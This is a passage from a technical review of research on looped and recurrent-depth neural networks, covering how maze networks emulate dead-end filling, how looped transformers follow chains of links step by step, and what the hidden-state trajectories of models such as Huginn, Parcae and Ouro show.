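Both networks did well when only the size changed. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved all 100 test mazes at every size up to 99 × 99. PI-Net was nearly perfect up to 59 × 59 and less accurate beyond that, and its accuracy was the same after 3,000 iterations as after 1,000. PI-Net's success also depended on a limit on how much its root finder stores from earlier steps. With the limit at 40, apparently the original setting, PI-Net failed on every 49 × 49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000.

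The second test allowed the start to have several open neighbours. On 9 × 9 mazes, the size used in training, DT-Net's accuracy fell from 100% to 72% and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. Running more iterations did not restore the lost accuracy. The failure rate stayed about the same as the mazes grew, but accuracy fell with each extra open neighbour at the start.

These failures are strange for a network that fills dead ends, because that method works on such mazes. The network may have learned a shortcut. In training, the start's only open neighbour is always on the route, so a network can mark it without checking. When the start has three open neighbours, the same shortcut would mark cells that lead to dead ends. This would fit the finding that mistakes are often in or next to the start cell, but it doesn't explain the outputs that leave out large parts of the route.

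The third test added loops by removing each wall between neighbouring cells with a fixed probability. Accuracy dropped quickly for both networks as this probability rose above zero. Running DT-Net for more than 30 iterations made no difference on these mazes, although on large loop-free mazes it keeps improving for many hundreds of iterations.

A network that fails on mazes with loops may still be searching. *When Intermediate Supervision Doesn't Help* trained recurrent convolutional networks to imitate systematic search strategies step by step. The networks reproduced the strategies on test mazes, but their performance collapsed on mazes with a different topology. They also generalised worse than networks trained only on finished solutions. A network can evidently imitate a search on familiar kinds of mazes without learning one that works on all mazes, so the details of a wrong answer matter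 more than the error itself.

### The same mistakes as dead-end filling

DT-Net's wrong answers still contained the mazes' loops, so Knutson and colleagues programmed dead-end filling and compared its outputs with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The outputs were identical on 98.8% of the mazes, including some that both methods got wrong.

The loop-free mazes in that set provide little evidence about the method, because any correct solver would agree with dead-end filling on them. The mazes with loops are much better evidence, because a network could fail on them in a huge number of ways, and DT-Net nearly always failed in the same way as dead-end filling. The exact match is also evidence against similar methods. For example, a procedure that kept only the cells on direct routes from start to goal would erase the hanging loop in the small maze above, which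 dead-end filling keeps.

PI-Net rarely matched dead-end filling exactly on large mazes or mazes with many loops. Its outputs looked similar but had pieces missing. Knutson and colleagues think it learned a poorer approximation of the same method.

They conclude that these networks partially learned an algorithm. The close match with dead-end filling is limited to mazes whose start is a dead end. On loop-free 9 × 9 mazes with other starts, dead-end filling is always right, so DT-Net, which is 72% accurate, agrees with it only 72% of the time.

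### Comparing the steps

Comparing the network's intermediate states with the algorithm's is a stronger test than comparing their outputs. Knutson and colleagues credit *Algorithm Design for Learned Algorithms* (Schwarzschild, McLeish and colleagues, 2023) with some evidence that DT-Net and dead-end filling agree in their intermediate states. They themselves claim only that DT-Net "emulates" dead-end filling, meaning that the final outputs agree.

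The post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes how, in February 2023, a researcher at FAR AI, an AI safety organisation, trained the network of Bansal and colleagues on 9 × 9 mazes and plotted its output on a 33 × 33 maze over 40 iterations. Negative values appeared at the dead ends and spread inward, while positive values spread from the start and goal. Values spread past a junction only after all but one of its branches had filled. The junction then became positive if any of the filled branches was positive, and negative otherwise.

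This is dead-end filling plus a positive signal, which the textbook method lacks. The researcher recognised the method only afterwards, when reading about maze-solving algorithms, which makes the identification more convincing. However, it rests on the outputs for one maze.

Esteves and colleagues saw a comparable spread in NeuralSolver, which in this test had to choose only the next move toward the goal. The latent state stopped changing at more and more cells over the iterations. The network's choice of move remained uncertain until iteration 10, when the state near the start settled. A signal spreading out from the goal could produce the same pattern, so this is weak evidence for dead-end filling.

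Another experiment suggests that the match with the textbook method is not exact at the level of single steps. In that method, a researcher could freeze each cell as soon as it reached its final value without affecting the result. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, tried this on a published maze network trained to avoid overthinking. The network solved none of 32 mazes when they froze the latent state at each pixel as soon as the right answer appeared there, but it solved all 32 when they waited four more iterations. The state at a pixel evidently needs to keep updating after its answer becomes readable, perhaps to pass information to its neighbours.

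### Training on mazes with loops

If the networks failed on loops because they had never seen any, more varied training should help. Knutson and colleagues trained three new networks on 9 × 9 mazes, varying the probability of removing each wall from 0 to 0.99. The networks were a DT-Net, an ordinary 30-layer network, and IT-Net, an equilibrium version of DT-Net that was easier to train than PI-Net.

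Overall accuracy jumped when the probability of removing each wall from a training maze rose from 0 to 0.01, especially for DT-Net. A loop-free 9 × 9 maze has 16 walls that could be removed, so at 0.01 only about 15% of the training mazes contain a loop (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Knutson and colleagues suggest that DT-Net may have switched to a different kind of algorithm that can handle loops.

They could not identify that algorithm, however, and the retrained networks were worse at extrapolating to larger mazes. The DT-Net trained on loop-free mazes solved all the larger loop-free mazes, but the others became less accurate as the test mazes differed more from the training mazes in size or number of loops. Some of that drop may occur because larger test mazes also have more loops. A 29 × 29 maze has 196 removable walls, so if each wall is removed with the same probability, it contains about 12 times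 as many loops as a 9 × 9 maze.

These results are evidence against the view that training finds a scalable algorithm. Networks trained on loop-free mazes learned something close to a simple algorithm with a known flaw. Training on varied mazes removed much of the flaw, but apparently did not produce a better algorithm that worked at every size. Breadth-first search would have solved all of the mazes, but the networks did not learn it, or at least not a version that scales.

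IT-Net may use yet another procedure. In two mazes with loops, it gave a single route instead of leaving the loop in place. One route was as short as possible, but the other took 11 steps when 8 would have been enough. Choosing one route is closer to search than dead-end filling is, but a breadth-first search would not have chosen the 11-step route. IT-Net also handled loops better than the other networks when none had been trained on mazes with loops.

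### Where the latent state ends up

Bansal and colleagues suggested that their maze networks succeed by settling at a fixed point. Knutson and colleagues tested this on 100 loop-free mazes of each size by recording the latent state from iterations 3,001 to 3,400, long after the answer had appeared.

They classified the results using *topological data analysis*, which describes the shape of a set of points. Each recorded state is a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the state. The method draws a ball around every point and gradually enlarges the balls until they merge. It counts the separate clusters and the rings, ignoring any that appear only over a narrow range of ball sizes. A fixed point gives one cluster and no rings, because all the states lie in nearly the same place. A state that jumps back and forth between two positions gives two clusters.

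PI-Net and IT-Net always reached a fixed point. DT-Net usually did not:

| DT-Net's final behaviour | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 | 29 × 29 | 39 × 39 | 49 × 49 | 59 × 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One ring | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two points | 79 | 88 | 95 | 100 | 98 | 98 |
| Two rings | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two clusters, one ring | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

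In the most common case, the state alternates between two points that the readout turns into the same picture. In a two-ring cycle, the state alternates between two separate rings and moves around each of them.

Knutson and colleagues found no correlation between final behaviour and accuracy, but this result is weak within DT-Net, because the network solves almost every loop-free maze after 3,000 iterations and so has very few failures to compare. The comparison between networks is more informative. DT-Net solved large mazes without settling, while PI-Net settled on every 69 × 69 maze and still got some of them wrong. Reaching a fixed point is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer.

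This rules out the strictest version of the view that repetition settles on an answer, but not a weaker version in which the answer settles while the state keeps changing. The weaker version is compatible with dead-end filling, which stops changing the maze once no dead ends are left.

### A wrong goal or a limited procedure?

Knutson and colleagues suggest that the failures on loops may be a case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the intended one, like the agent that heads for red objects instead of doors. Here the intended goal would be to find the shortest route, but the network might have learned to remove dead ends, which gives the same output on every training maze.

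The description fits DT-Net's behavior on mazes with loops reasonably well, since it competently removes their dead ends. It doesn't fit the failures that depend on what the start looks like. A network whose goal was to remove dead ends would succeed on loop-free mazes regardless of the start, but DT-Net fails on 28% of the small ones, so it isn't competently pursuing either goal there.

"A procedure that is correct only for the training mazes" describes both failures without assuming that the network has a goal, which none of these experiments looked for. A system with a goal should try something else when its usual method gets stuck, whereas a procedure would just stop making progress. On mazes with loops, DT-Net's output stays the same after 30 iterations, which looks much more like a procedure that has stopped.

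The FAR AI post calls the network "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points in a maze, but adds that the network's range of goals is too narrow to reveal much about more capable mesa-optimizers. Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches, so even this qualified label is generous. The researcher moved on to the Sokoban network, where there was more to find.

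Knutson and colleagues also ask whether these networks learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. Dead-end filling is simple enough for a model with only 18 weights to learn. Hoover, Blayney and Whittington (2026), in *Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000× Faster than Looped Models*, trained such a model on solved mazes in 0.13 seconds. It solved all 1,000 test mazes, each 30 × 30 with a single route, while the best of seven looped networks solved 99.2% after hours of training. The 18 weights define an energy, which the model lowers by changing one cell at a time. It begins with every open cell switched on, and each change switches off one dead-end cell.

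This model's objective is an explicit energy function, and the correct route does not minimize it. On every maze that Hoover and colleagues used for development, switching off all the free cells gave a lower energy than the correct route, so a perfect optimizer would erase the route. The model finds the route because it starts with all the open cells on and stops when no single change lowers the energy, which happens when only the route is left. A model can therefore solve every loop-free maze while lowering an energy whose minimum is the wrong answer, so even perfect accuracy on these mazes is no evidence that a network is optimizing the right objective.

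## Does each iteration carry the computation one step further?

If a network runs a repeated procedure, each iteration should move the solution forward by a regular amount, whereas progress can come at any depth if repetition only imitates a deeper stack of layers. Mazes are a poor test of this because people can't say in advance what a correct half-finished answer looks like. Following a chain of links is a better test because each step has one right answer.

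### Three ways to follow a chain

In the permutation 1→4→2→5→3→1, the node four hops from 1 is 3. Three kinds of network that have to name this node would hold different information at the intermediate steps.

| After iteration | One hop per iteration | Doubling | Unstructured deep stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | where two hops lead from every node: 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 4→5, 5→1 | nothing predictable |
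| 2 | 2 | where four hops lead: 1→3, 2→4, 3→5, 4→1, 5→2 | nothing predictable |
| 3 | 5 | where eight hops lead: 1→5, 2→1, 3→2, 4→3, 5→4 | nothing predictable |

The first procedure reaches the answer at iteration 4, while the second reaches it at iteration 2 and can stop there. The deep stack might contain no readable node until its last layers, or it might contain several at once.

Doubling is a realistic option for a transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal use it to solve graph connectivity, and *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* proves that ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2 layers are enough to follow *k* references through a sequence, so five layers are enough for eight references.

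### Walking round a permutation

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on this task with 16 nodes in a single cycle and up to 15 hops. The prompt lists the links in shuffled order. Their main looped network runs a block of four layers eight times and has 3.2 million weights. They compared it with an unlooped network of 32 separate layers, which has the same effective depth but 25.7 million weights. The table shows how many of five training runs solved every hop length.

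| Training | Looped | Unlooped |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate 0.001 | 5 | 0 |
| Learning rate 0.0003 | 5 | 4 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Learning rate 0.001, extra loss at layers 8, 16 and 24 | not tried | 2 |

The looped network does far better in the first row, but the second row shows that the unlooped network can also solve the task if it learns more slowly. Sharing weights made the solution easier to find over a wider range of settings, though the looped networks also had a different initialisation and a signal marking each iteration, which may explain some of the benefit. With 32 nodes, the results were too erratic to prove much. The looped network solved the first six hops in one run, one hop in another and none in the third, while the unlooped network never got past the first hop.

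To locate the intermediate nodes, Sesodia and colleagues trained a linear probe for each hop after every layer, reading the latent state just before the answer. They subtracted the accuracy of a probe trained on shuffled labels and called a node readable when the difference reached 0.5. These are the layers where each node on a four-hop walk first became readable, in one training run of each kind:

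| Network | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looped, learning rate 0.0003 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| Unlooped, learning rate 0.0003 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 30 |
| Unlooped, extra loss | 10 | 17 | 22 | 24 |

Each iteration has four layers, so the looped network takes two iterations to make the first hop and then makes one hop per iteration. The unlooped network gives the same answers but shows almost no sign of these hops in its first 25 layers. Networks with equal scores at equal effective depth can therefore compute quite differently. However, looping isn't the only way to produce this stepwise pattern, because the unlooped network also showed it when trained with the extra loss.

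On eight-hop walks, the number of hops per iteration depended on how Sesodia and colleagues divided the layers. A two-layer block with 16 iterations made about one hop per iteration in two of three runs and finished by iteration 12. An eight-layer block with four iterations made several hops per iteration. They conclude that the iteration budget determines how many hops the network makes per iteration. But both networks have 32 effective layers, and each iteration of the second has four times as many layers, so the number of hops per layer differs much less.

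The two-layer network also followed the cycle forward when going backward would have been shorter. In a cycle of 16 nodes, 12 hops forward lead to the same node as four hops back. Probes detected all 12 nodes on the forward route and only weak traces of the backward route.

Sesodia and colleagues then tested whether the network uses the information the probes read. Partway through a six-hop walk, they replaced the latent state at the answer position with the one from a second prompt, which had the same links but a different start. In two of three runs, replacing the state after the second iteration made the network give the second prompt's answer every time. In the third run, this did not happen every time until the state was replaced after the sixth iteration.

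So the state determines the answer, but it might hold more than the current node. A harder test used the state from a second prompt with different links. If that state held only "now at node 3", the network should continue from node 3 along the first prompt's links. It did so above chance in only one of five runs, and in at most 19% of cases in that run. Sesodia and colleagues call looped transformers "iterative program learners", which fits the orderly advance better than it fits this result.

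### Training sets the pace

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, measured the pace on a task much like tracking cups in a shell game. The input is a list of shuffles of four objects, and the network has to give the combined effect of all the shuffles so far at every position in the list. The correct answers spread from the beginning of the list at a steady rate, which depended on how many iterations training allowed:

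| Iterations allowed for a list of *n* shuffles | Positions solved per iteration |
|---|---|
| 2*n* | 0.51 |
| *n* | 1.00 |
| *n*/2 | 2.00 |
| *n*/4 | 4.00 |

The networks learned to work just fast enough to finish. This is good evidence that they repeat a procedure, but one step per iteration is the wrong thing to look for, because each iteration can do as much of the computation as training requires.

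Zhang and colleagues also limited some networks to a number of iterations that grew only with the logarithm of the list's length, which would suit doubling. These networks still advanced at a constant rate of about two positions per iteration and ran out of iterations on long lists. With 32 shuffles, their accuracy rose from 69% at the eight iterations used in training to 97% at 16, then fell to 78% at 48, a clear case of overthinking.

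Once a latent state has settled, all further iterations look alike, whatever the earlier ones did. Similarity between late iterations is therefore not evidence that the network is running a step-by-step algorithm.

### Chains of stored facts

In these tasks, the prompt contains the links, but a language model more often has to combine facts stored in its weights. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", it needs one fact to identify John Lennon and another to identify Yoko Ono. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied such questions with invented facts, training networks to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

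The first experiment tested whether a network can combine facts that it has only seen separately. The training data contained 40,000 single facts, along with two-hop questions that used only 95% of them. The test questions combined the other 5%. A four-layer network run once and an ordinary eight-layer network both failed completely. The same four layers run twice began to succeed after about 7,000 passes through the data. With four iterations, training took about 2,000 passes.

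The eight-layer network could find the first fact, but often only near its last layers. The second fact must then be stored in the remaining layers, but nothing in training pushed those layers to store a fact that had never served as a second hop. A looped network avoids this problem because it uses the same weights again at the next iteration. In this case looping did something that an equal number of separate layers did not, which counts against the view that it is only a way to add depth with fewer parameters.

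In a second test, Kohli and colleagues made the questions longer one hop at a time, moving on when the network reached 95% accuracy. The network trained with varying numbers of iterations needed over 1.3 million updates to learn questions of up to four hops, but very few more to learn those of up to 19. This would be expected if the hard part was finding a step that can repeat.

No network solved chains much longer than those it was trained on when run for the same number of iterations as in training. Running more iterations helped the networks trained with at least five. A network trained with six iterations on chains of up to 13 hops reached 17 hops, and one trained with eight on chains of up to 16 reached 24. When all the networks were trained on chains of at most 12 hops, the six-iteration network reached 14 and the eight-iteration network reached 19. A network trained with a count that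 varied between two and eight also reached 19.

Overthinking eventually set in everywhere. For chains of every length, the margin by which the right answer beat its closest rival rose with more iterations, peaked and then shrank. The peak was lower for longer chains, so they had less margin to lose. Varying the number of iterations in training slowed the decline, but beyond 15 iterations even the network trained this way gained nothing on longer chains. Input injection, which helps so much on mazes, did not eliminate overthinking.

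In an earlier version of the experiment, the networks seemed to extrapolate much further. Those trained on up to 40 hops did well at 80. Kohli and colleagues then replaced parts of the latent state on a 60-hop question and found that only the last few relations affected the answer. Different starting points in that dataset often led to the same end, so the network could guess the end from the last few relations. When they rebuilt the data so that every relation was a permutation, different starting points no longer merged, and the networks no longer extrapolated as far. Success on longer chains is weak evidence of step-by-step computation unless this kind of shortcut has been ruled out.

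Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, examined the internal states of the six-iteration network that Kohli and colleagues released. On ten-hop chains, probes could typically decode the chain up to hop 1 after the first iteration, and up to hops 3, 5 and 8 after the next three. They then replaced only the part of the latent state that identifies the entity reached so far, using the same part from a chain with a different start but the same remaining relations. Between the second and fifth iterations, the network gave the answer implied by the new entity in 79% to 97% of cases. Random changes of the same size produced that answer in 10% to 21% of cases.

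Massoli and colleagues also took replacements from chains that had reached the same entity by another route. The answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases, so the network evidently continues from the entity it has reached, regardless of the route. This is the strongest causal evidence here for a reusable step, but it comes from a single trained network. The test is also easier than the one with different links, because both chains draw on the same stored facts.

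### Same weights, different steps

Even with shared weights, an iteration can do different things to different latent states. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained 12 networks to walk eight hops through a ten-node graph in eight iterations, scoring only the final answer. They applied the readout after each iteration to see which node each network had reached. Five networks advanced one hop per iteration. Two advanced two hops per iteration, reached the final node early and stayed there. The other five were irregular, and one of them jumped seven hops in a single iteration.

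The readout may account for some of this irregularity. In most of the runs that Sesodia and colleagues examined, it skipped intermediate nodes that a probe could still find. Even so, runs with identical training clearly progressed at different paces.

Wu and colleagues could also control how far the network moved in its next step. After the network had finished its walk, they froze its weights and trained a linear adjustment to the latent state, applied before one extra iteration. One adjustment made the network move to the next node in 99.6% of cases, and another made it move two nodes in 98.2%. Without any adjustment, it moved one node 48.2% of the time. The adjustment changes each token's state separately, so it cannot look up a link itself, and the frozen layers have to do so.

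The choice of step depends largely on attention. Wu and colleagues ran the same input with each adjustment and swapped the attention patterns in the block's second layer between the two runs. Giving the one-hop run the two-hop pattern raised its share of two-hop answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse swap raised the two-hop run's share of one-hop answers from 0.5% to 78.5%.

The adjustments seem to select from steps the networks already learned in training. Wu and colleagues trained some networks to advance one hop at every iteration. They could steer these networks to make one hop in every case, but two hops in only 13.2% of cases. When networks were scored only on the final answer, steering produced one hop in 66.5% of cases and two hops in 50.5%.

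Steering also becomes less reliable when repeated. The one-hop adjustment worked 93.6% of the time for two iterations, a little over half the time for three, and no better than guessing by the eighth. Each step evidently leaves the state slightly unfit for the next, which may partly explain overthinking. In language models, whether iterations repeat one step depends on what is measured. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that the effect on the next state is nearly constant, but the effect on the final output varies with depth.

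### Which iteration a training example affects

*Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (Kaissis, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2026) extends a standard method for estimating how much a training example *z* influenced the answer to a test example *z*′. The standard method compares the weight changes that would reduce the error on each example. If the two changes point in the same direction, training on *z* helped with *z*′.

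In a looped network, the change that would help with *z*′ is a sum over iterations, *φ*₁ + *φ*₂ + … + *φ*_T, because the same weights act each time. Kaissis and colleagues compare each term separately:

*I*ₜ(*z*, *z*′) = Σₖ *η*ₖ *g*ₖ(*z*) · *φ*ₜ,ₖ(*z*′),

where *k* runs over saved versions of the network, *η*ₖ is the learning rate and *g*ₖ(*z*) is the gradient for the training example. If the terms for three iterations were +3, −2 and +1, the standard method would report only their total, 2.

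They applied this to a one-layer looped transformer that was trained on parity with up to about 20 bits and had perfect accuracy at 40 bits. On the alternating input 0101…, the influence rose and fell every four iterations. The latent state followed the same cycle, passing through four clusters in turn. Kaissis and colleagues then replaced the readout with a table listing a parity for each cluster. The table was always correct on alternating inputs, even ones longer than any in training, and about 93% correct on the ordinary 40-bit test.

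A procedure that adds one bit per iteration would produce this rhythm, because the running parity of 0101… repeats 0, 1, 1, 0. However, Wu and colleagues trained their own parity networks and found bands of high accuracy four iterations apart on varied inputs, so the rhythm may come partly from the network itself. The table shows that the clusters encode the answer, but nobody has moved the state from one cluster to another to see whether the count changes.

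The method is less informative about a 328-million-parameter chat model that Kaissis and colleagues trained with an average of four iterations. On school mathematics problems, later iterations had steadily more influence, and the last usually accounted for at least half of the total, however many iterations the model ran. The researchers suggest that the model keeps a hidden count of its iterations. A state that settles as the model iterates would explain this more simply, without a counter. If each iteration halves the effect of earlier changes, the last one has half of the total influence, the one before it a quarter, and so on.

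### Following a chain leaves nothing to choose

Regular progress across iterations is good evidence that a network can learn an algorithm by repeating the same layers, especially when a researcher has changed the current position and the network has continued from the new one. It is also evidence that extra depth alone is not the full explanation, at least on tasks that have clear steps and that training covers at every length.

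Following a permutation one step further with each iteration is not evidence of search. In the permutation above, node 4 leads only to node 2, so a network at node 4 has no alternatives to represent or evaluate. Even a perfect walk therefore fails the first three of the four criteria. Doubling fails to show search too, because it works out where every node leads without comparing routes.

The task would involve a choice if node 4 led to both 2 and 3 and the network had to reach a named goal in the fewest hops. Researchers could use probes to check whether the latent state holds both branches and some measure of how close each comes to the goal. They could then alter that measure to see whether the network switches branches.

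## What the hidden states of recurrent-depth language models do

In a chain-following task, researchers know which node a network should have reached after each step, but with ordinary text, nobody can say in advance what a language model's latent state should contain after five iterations on the word "school". Many researchers have therefore started with the *trajectory*, the path that a token's latent state takes from one iteration to the next, and tried to infer from its shape what the model is doing.

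### Ways to follow a latent state

In Huginn, every point on a trajectory is a list of 5,280 numbers, which is too many to plot. *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the few directions in which the states vary most, so a researcher can plot the path along two of them at a time. Each plot leaves out the other directions, so a path that looks like a circle may also be moving steadily in a direction that isn't shown.

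Measuring the steps avoids this loss. If Δₖ is the change in the state at iteration *k*, its length shows how far the state moved, and the cosine of the angle between Δₖ and Δₖ₋₁ shows how much it turned. A cosine of 1 means no change in direction, 0 means a right-angle turn and −1 means a reversal. The rule 0.5*u* + 2 gives steps that halve in length each time and a cosine of 1, while 4 − *u* gives steps that never shrink and a cosine of −1. These measurements don't show what the state represents, and an average over thousands of tokens can hide a few that behave differently.

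*Early decoding* applies the readout to an unfinished state to see which tokens rank highest. It is the only one of these methods that produces words, but it can't detect anything the readout ignores. The readout may also produce nonsense when given a kind of state it never received in training.

### Orbits and sliders in Huginn

Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn for 128 iterations, treated the last state as an approximate endpoint, and measured how far each earlier state was from it. The states for key words in the question and for the first words of the reply took longest to get close to their endpoints. The three dots of an ellipsis are identical tokens, but their states behaved differently, so a state's path depends on context as well as on the token.

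They then used PCA to plot the hidden states of a few chosen tokens along six directions, two per plot. Many tokens went straight to a fixed point. The token "3", in a school problem about a three-egg omelette, looped in all three plots, a pattern they call an orbit. Words such as "makes" and "thinks" often orbited too. The token "wrong" drifted steadily in one direction, which they call a slider.

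Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits could work like the periodic patterns in some ordinary transformers trained on arithmetic, and that a slider could count iterations. Some small networks trained to add represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation, as on a clock face. Both suggestions are guesses from the plots. The only relevant check was to restart the model from different random states, which produced the same orbits, fixed points and drifts. This shows that the patterns come from the model and its input rather than the starting noise, but not that the model uses them.

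The state's position on an orbit is also poorly suited to storing a result, because it changes at every iteration. The stored result would depend on exactly when the model stopped, and Huginn's training with random iteration counts discourages that dependence. The orbit's size or plane could still carry information.

Large orbits are also rare. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) classified every token in the GSM8K test questions. Without a system prompt (instructions placed before the question), only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did not reach a fixed point. The share was 0.14% with the long prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, which describes a careful and methodical assistant. Replacing that prompt with blank padding of the same length gave 0.05%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase.

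Blayney and colleagues warn that these figures depend on thresholds they set by eye. They counted a token as settled if at least 90% of its states had a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with its last state, which allows an angle of up to 18 degrees. A state circling within that range would count as settled, so small orbits may be more common than the figures suggest. But even with the long prompt, only 2.8% of the questions contained any token that failed the test, so large orbits can't be Huginn's usual way of doing arithmetic.

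### Small steps within a block, large steps between blocks

Pappone and colleagues measured how far the hidden state moved at each iteration. Their 12-layer model has three separate loops, one around layer 4, one around layers 5 and 6, and one around layer 7. Within each loop, the steps shrank quickly, typically in the first 5 to 10 iterations, and this became more pronounced as training went on.

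Each step also turned from the direction of the one before. Late in training, the cosine between consecutive steps settled at about 0.5 to 0.65, or an angle of 50 to 60 degrees. This is well short of a right angle, although Pappone and colleagues call the steps "increasingly orthogonal". If all the turns lay in one plane, the state would spiral toward a point, circling it once every six or seven iterations.

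Moves between loops were much larger. To compare the two, Pappone and colleagues divide the distance from the last state of one loop to the first state of the next by the average step within the loop:

drift-to-loop ratio = (distance between loops) / (average step within the loop).

The ratio was far above 1 at both boundaries. The researchers conclude that loops make fine adjustments to the state, while moving from one block to the next makes coarser ones.

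However, the ratio depends on how long the loop runs. Suppose the steps are 8, 4, 2 and 1, and the move to the next loop is 15. The average step is 3.75, so the ratio is 4. If the loop runs for four more iterations and each step is still half the previous one, the average falls to about 2 and the ratio rises to 7.5, even though the two blocks are the same. It would be fairer to compare the move between loops with the total distance covered within the loop, and in this example the two are about equal.

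A small step may also have a large effect. If part of the state records which person a sentence is about, a small change there could replace one name with another and alter everything that follows. Pappone and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is observational and comes from a single model.

### Settled between iterations, moving within them

A state can reach a fixed point across iterations and still change a good deal within each one. Suppose the repeated block has two layers, where the first replaces *u* with 0.5*u* + 3 and the second subtracts 1. Together they replace *u* with 0.5*u* + 2, which has its fixed point at 4. Once the state has settled, in every iteration the first layer takes it from 4 to 5 and the second takes it back to 4, so each layer's output stays at its own fixed value.

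Blayney and colleagues proved that this holds for any looped block that reaches a fixed point. They observed such cycles in Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped model. In an orbit, by contrast, the state changes from one complete iteration to the next. Once the cycle is constant, each layer gives the same attention to the same tokens in every iteration. The model then repeats one computation on one input, so further iterations cannot introduce a new candidate. Ouro kept drifting and never reached a fixed point.

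Blayney and colleagues also examined what happens within one cycle. Ordinary transformers tend to work in stages. Some layers mix information between tokens, later layers build a compact representation of the text, and the last refine the next-token prediction. To track the mixing, the researchers scored how widely each layer spreads its attention, from 0 for a single token to 1 for an even spread. They then correlated the scores over one iteration, including any entry and exit layers, with the scores across an ordinary model's full depth.

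| Looped model | Ordinary model | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Converted Llama | Llama | 0.89 |
| Parcae | Parcae trained with one iteration | 0.81 |
| Ouro | Llama | 0.47 |
| Huginn | Llama | −0.24 |

The first result is the least surprising, since the converted model started with Llama's weights. Parcae and Ouro were looped from the beginning and still came to resemble ordinary models, though Ouro only moderately. Huginn did not, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to its rescaling of the state in every layer. This rescaling prevents the very large values that seem to drive these stages in other models.

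Three of these four models go through a similar sequence of stages in each iteration. This complicates the view that looping only adds depth, because in that case a single sequence should stretch across all the iterations. But breadth of attention is a coarse measure, since two layers can spread their attention equally widely while collecting quite different information.

Hidden states can also converge because of the architecture alone. Blayney and colleagues built untrained 12-layer loops with random weights. Most versions with input injection converged to a fixed point, and none without it were stable. Convergence is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to refine an answer.

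### What stability does for extra iterations

Blayney and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on small Parcae models with 140 million parameters. In Parcae, the new state is the old state multiplied by a learned matrix, plus a contribution from the input, plus the output of the layers. They replaced the matrix with a single number *ρ*, which sets how much of the old state is carried over directly.

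If everything else added 1 at each iteration, a state with *ρ* = 0.25 would level off at 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33. With *ρ* = 1, it would reach 16 after 16 iterations and 128 after 128.

The models were trained with an average of eight iterations and a maximum of 16, then run for up to 128. With *ρ* = 1, the state kept growing, text prediction got worse beyond the training range, and the attention stages drifted. With *ρ* = 0.25, the state, prediction quality and attention stages all stayed steady. Since little besides *ρ* differed, this is good evidence that stability stops extra iterations from doing harm. But predictions didn't improve beyond the training range, so it isn't evidence that extra iterations help. Blayney and colleagues leave open whether settling helps reasoning or restricts it.

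The number of tokens that count as settled depends on the test. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, called a token settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first. By this test, 98% to 100% of tokens settled in Huginn, Parcae and a converted OLMo model, 93% to 96% in the larger Ouro base model, and only 10% to 19% in the smaller one. But shrinking steps don't guarantee an endpoint, since the total length of steps of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on grows without limit. Blayney and colleagues found something similar in the smaller Ouro model, whose steps became small over a long run although it never reached a fixed point.

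In a blunter test, Olszowiec and colleagues added random noise to the state as it entered the loop. Noise 50 times as large as the starting state hardly affected the models with input injection, but noise only four times as large as the starting state made Ouro produce broken or unrelated text. This is expected, because Ouro's starting state is its only copy of the prompt. The test shows which models can recover from damage, but random noise is too crude to show what any part of the state means.

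### Looking for intermediate answers

If iterations replace written reasoning, intermediate results might appear in the latent state before the final answer. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for such results in Huginn using questions such as "What is (9 + 8) * 2?". They told the model to answer without writing any steps and ran it for 16 iterations, so each answer passed through 68 layers. It got only 19% of about 2,000 questions right.

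Lu and colleagues decoded the state after every layer in two ways. The *logit lens* rescales the state and compares it directly with each token in the vocabulary. The *coda lens* first passes the state through Huginn's two exit layers. Both lenses rank all the tokens, and the researchers tracked the rank of the model's final answer from layer to layer.

The two methods gave sharply different results. After the fourth and last layer of the loop, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships" on one question, while the coda lens gave the digits 6, 5, 1, 7 and 2 from the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer" and "clarification". The answer's rank therefore swung up and down with every iteration.

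The coda lens works on the output of the fourth layer and fails elsewhere because the exit layers receive only that output in normal use. A researcher who used one method on one layer could easily and wrongly conclude that the model was processing something related to friendship.

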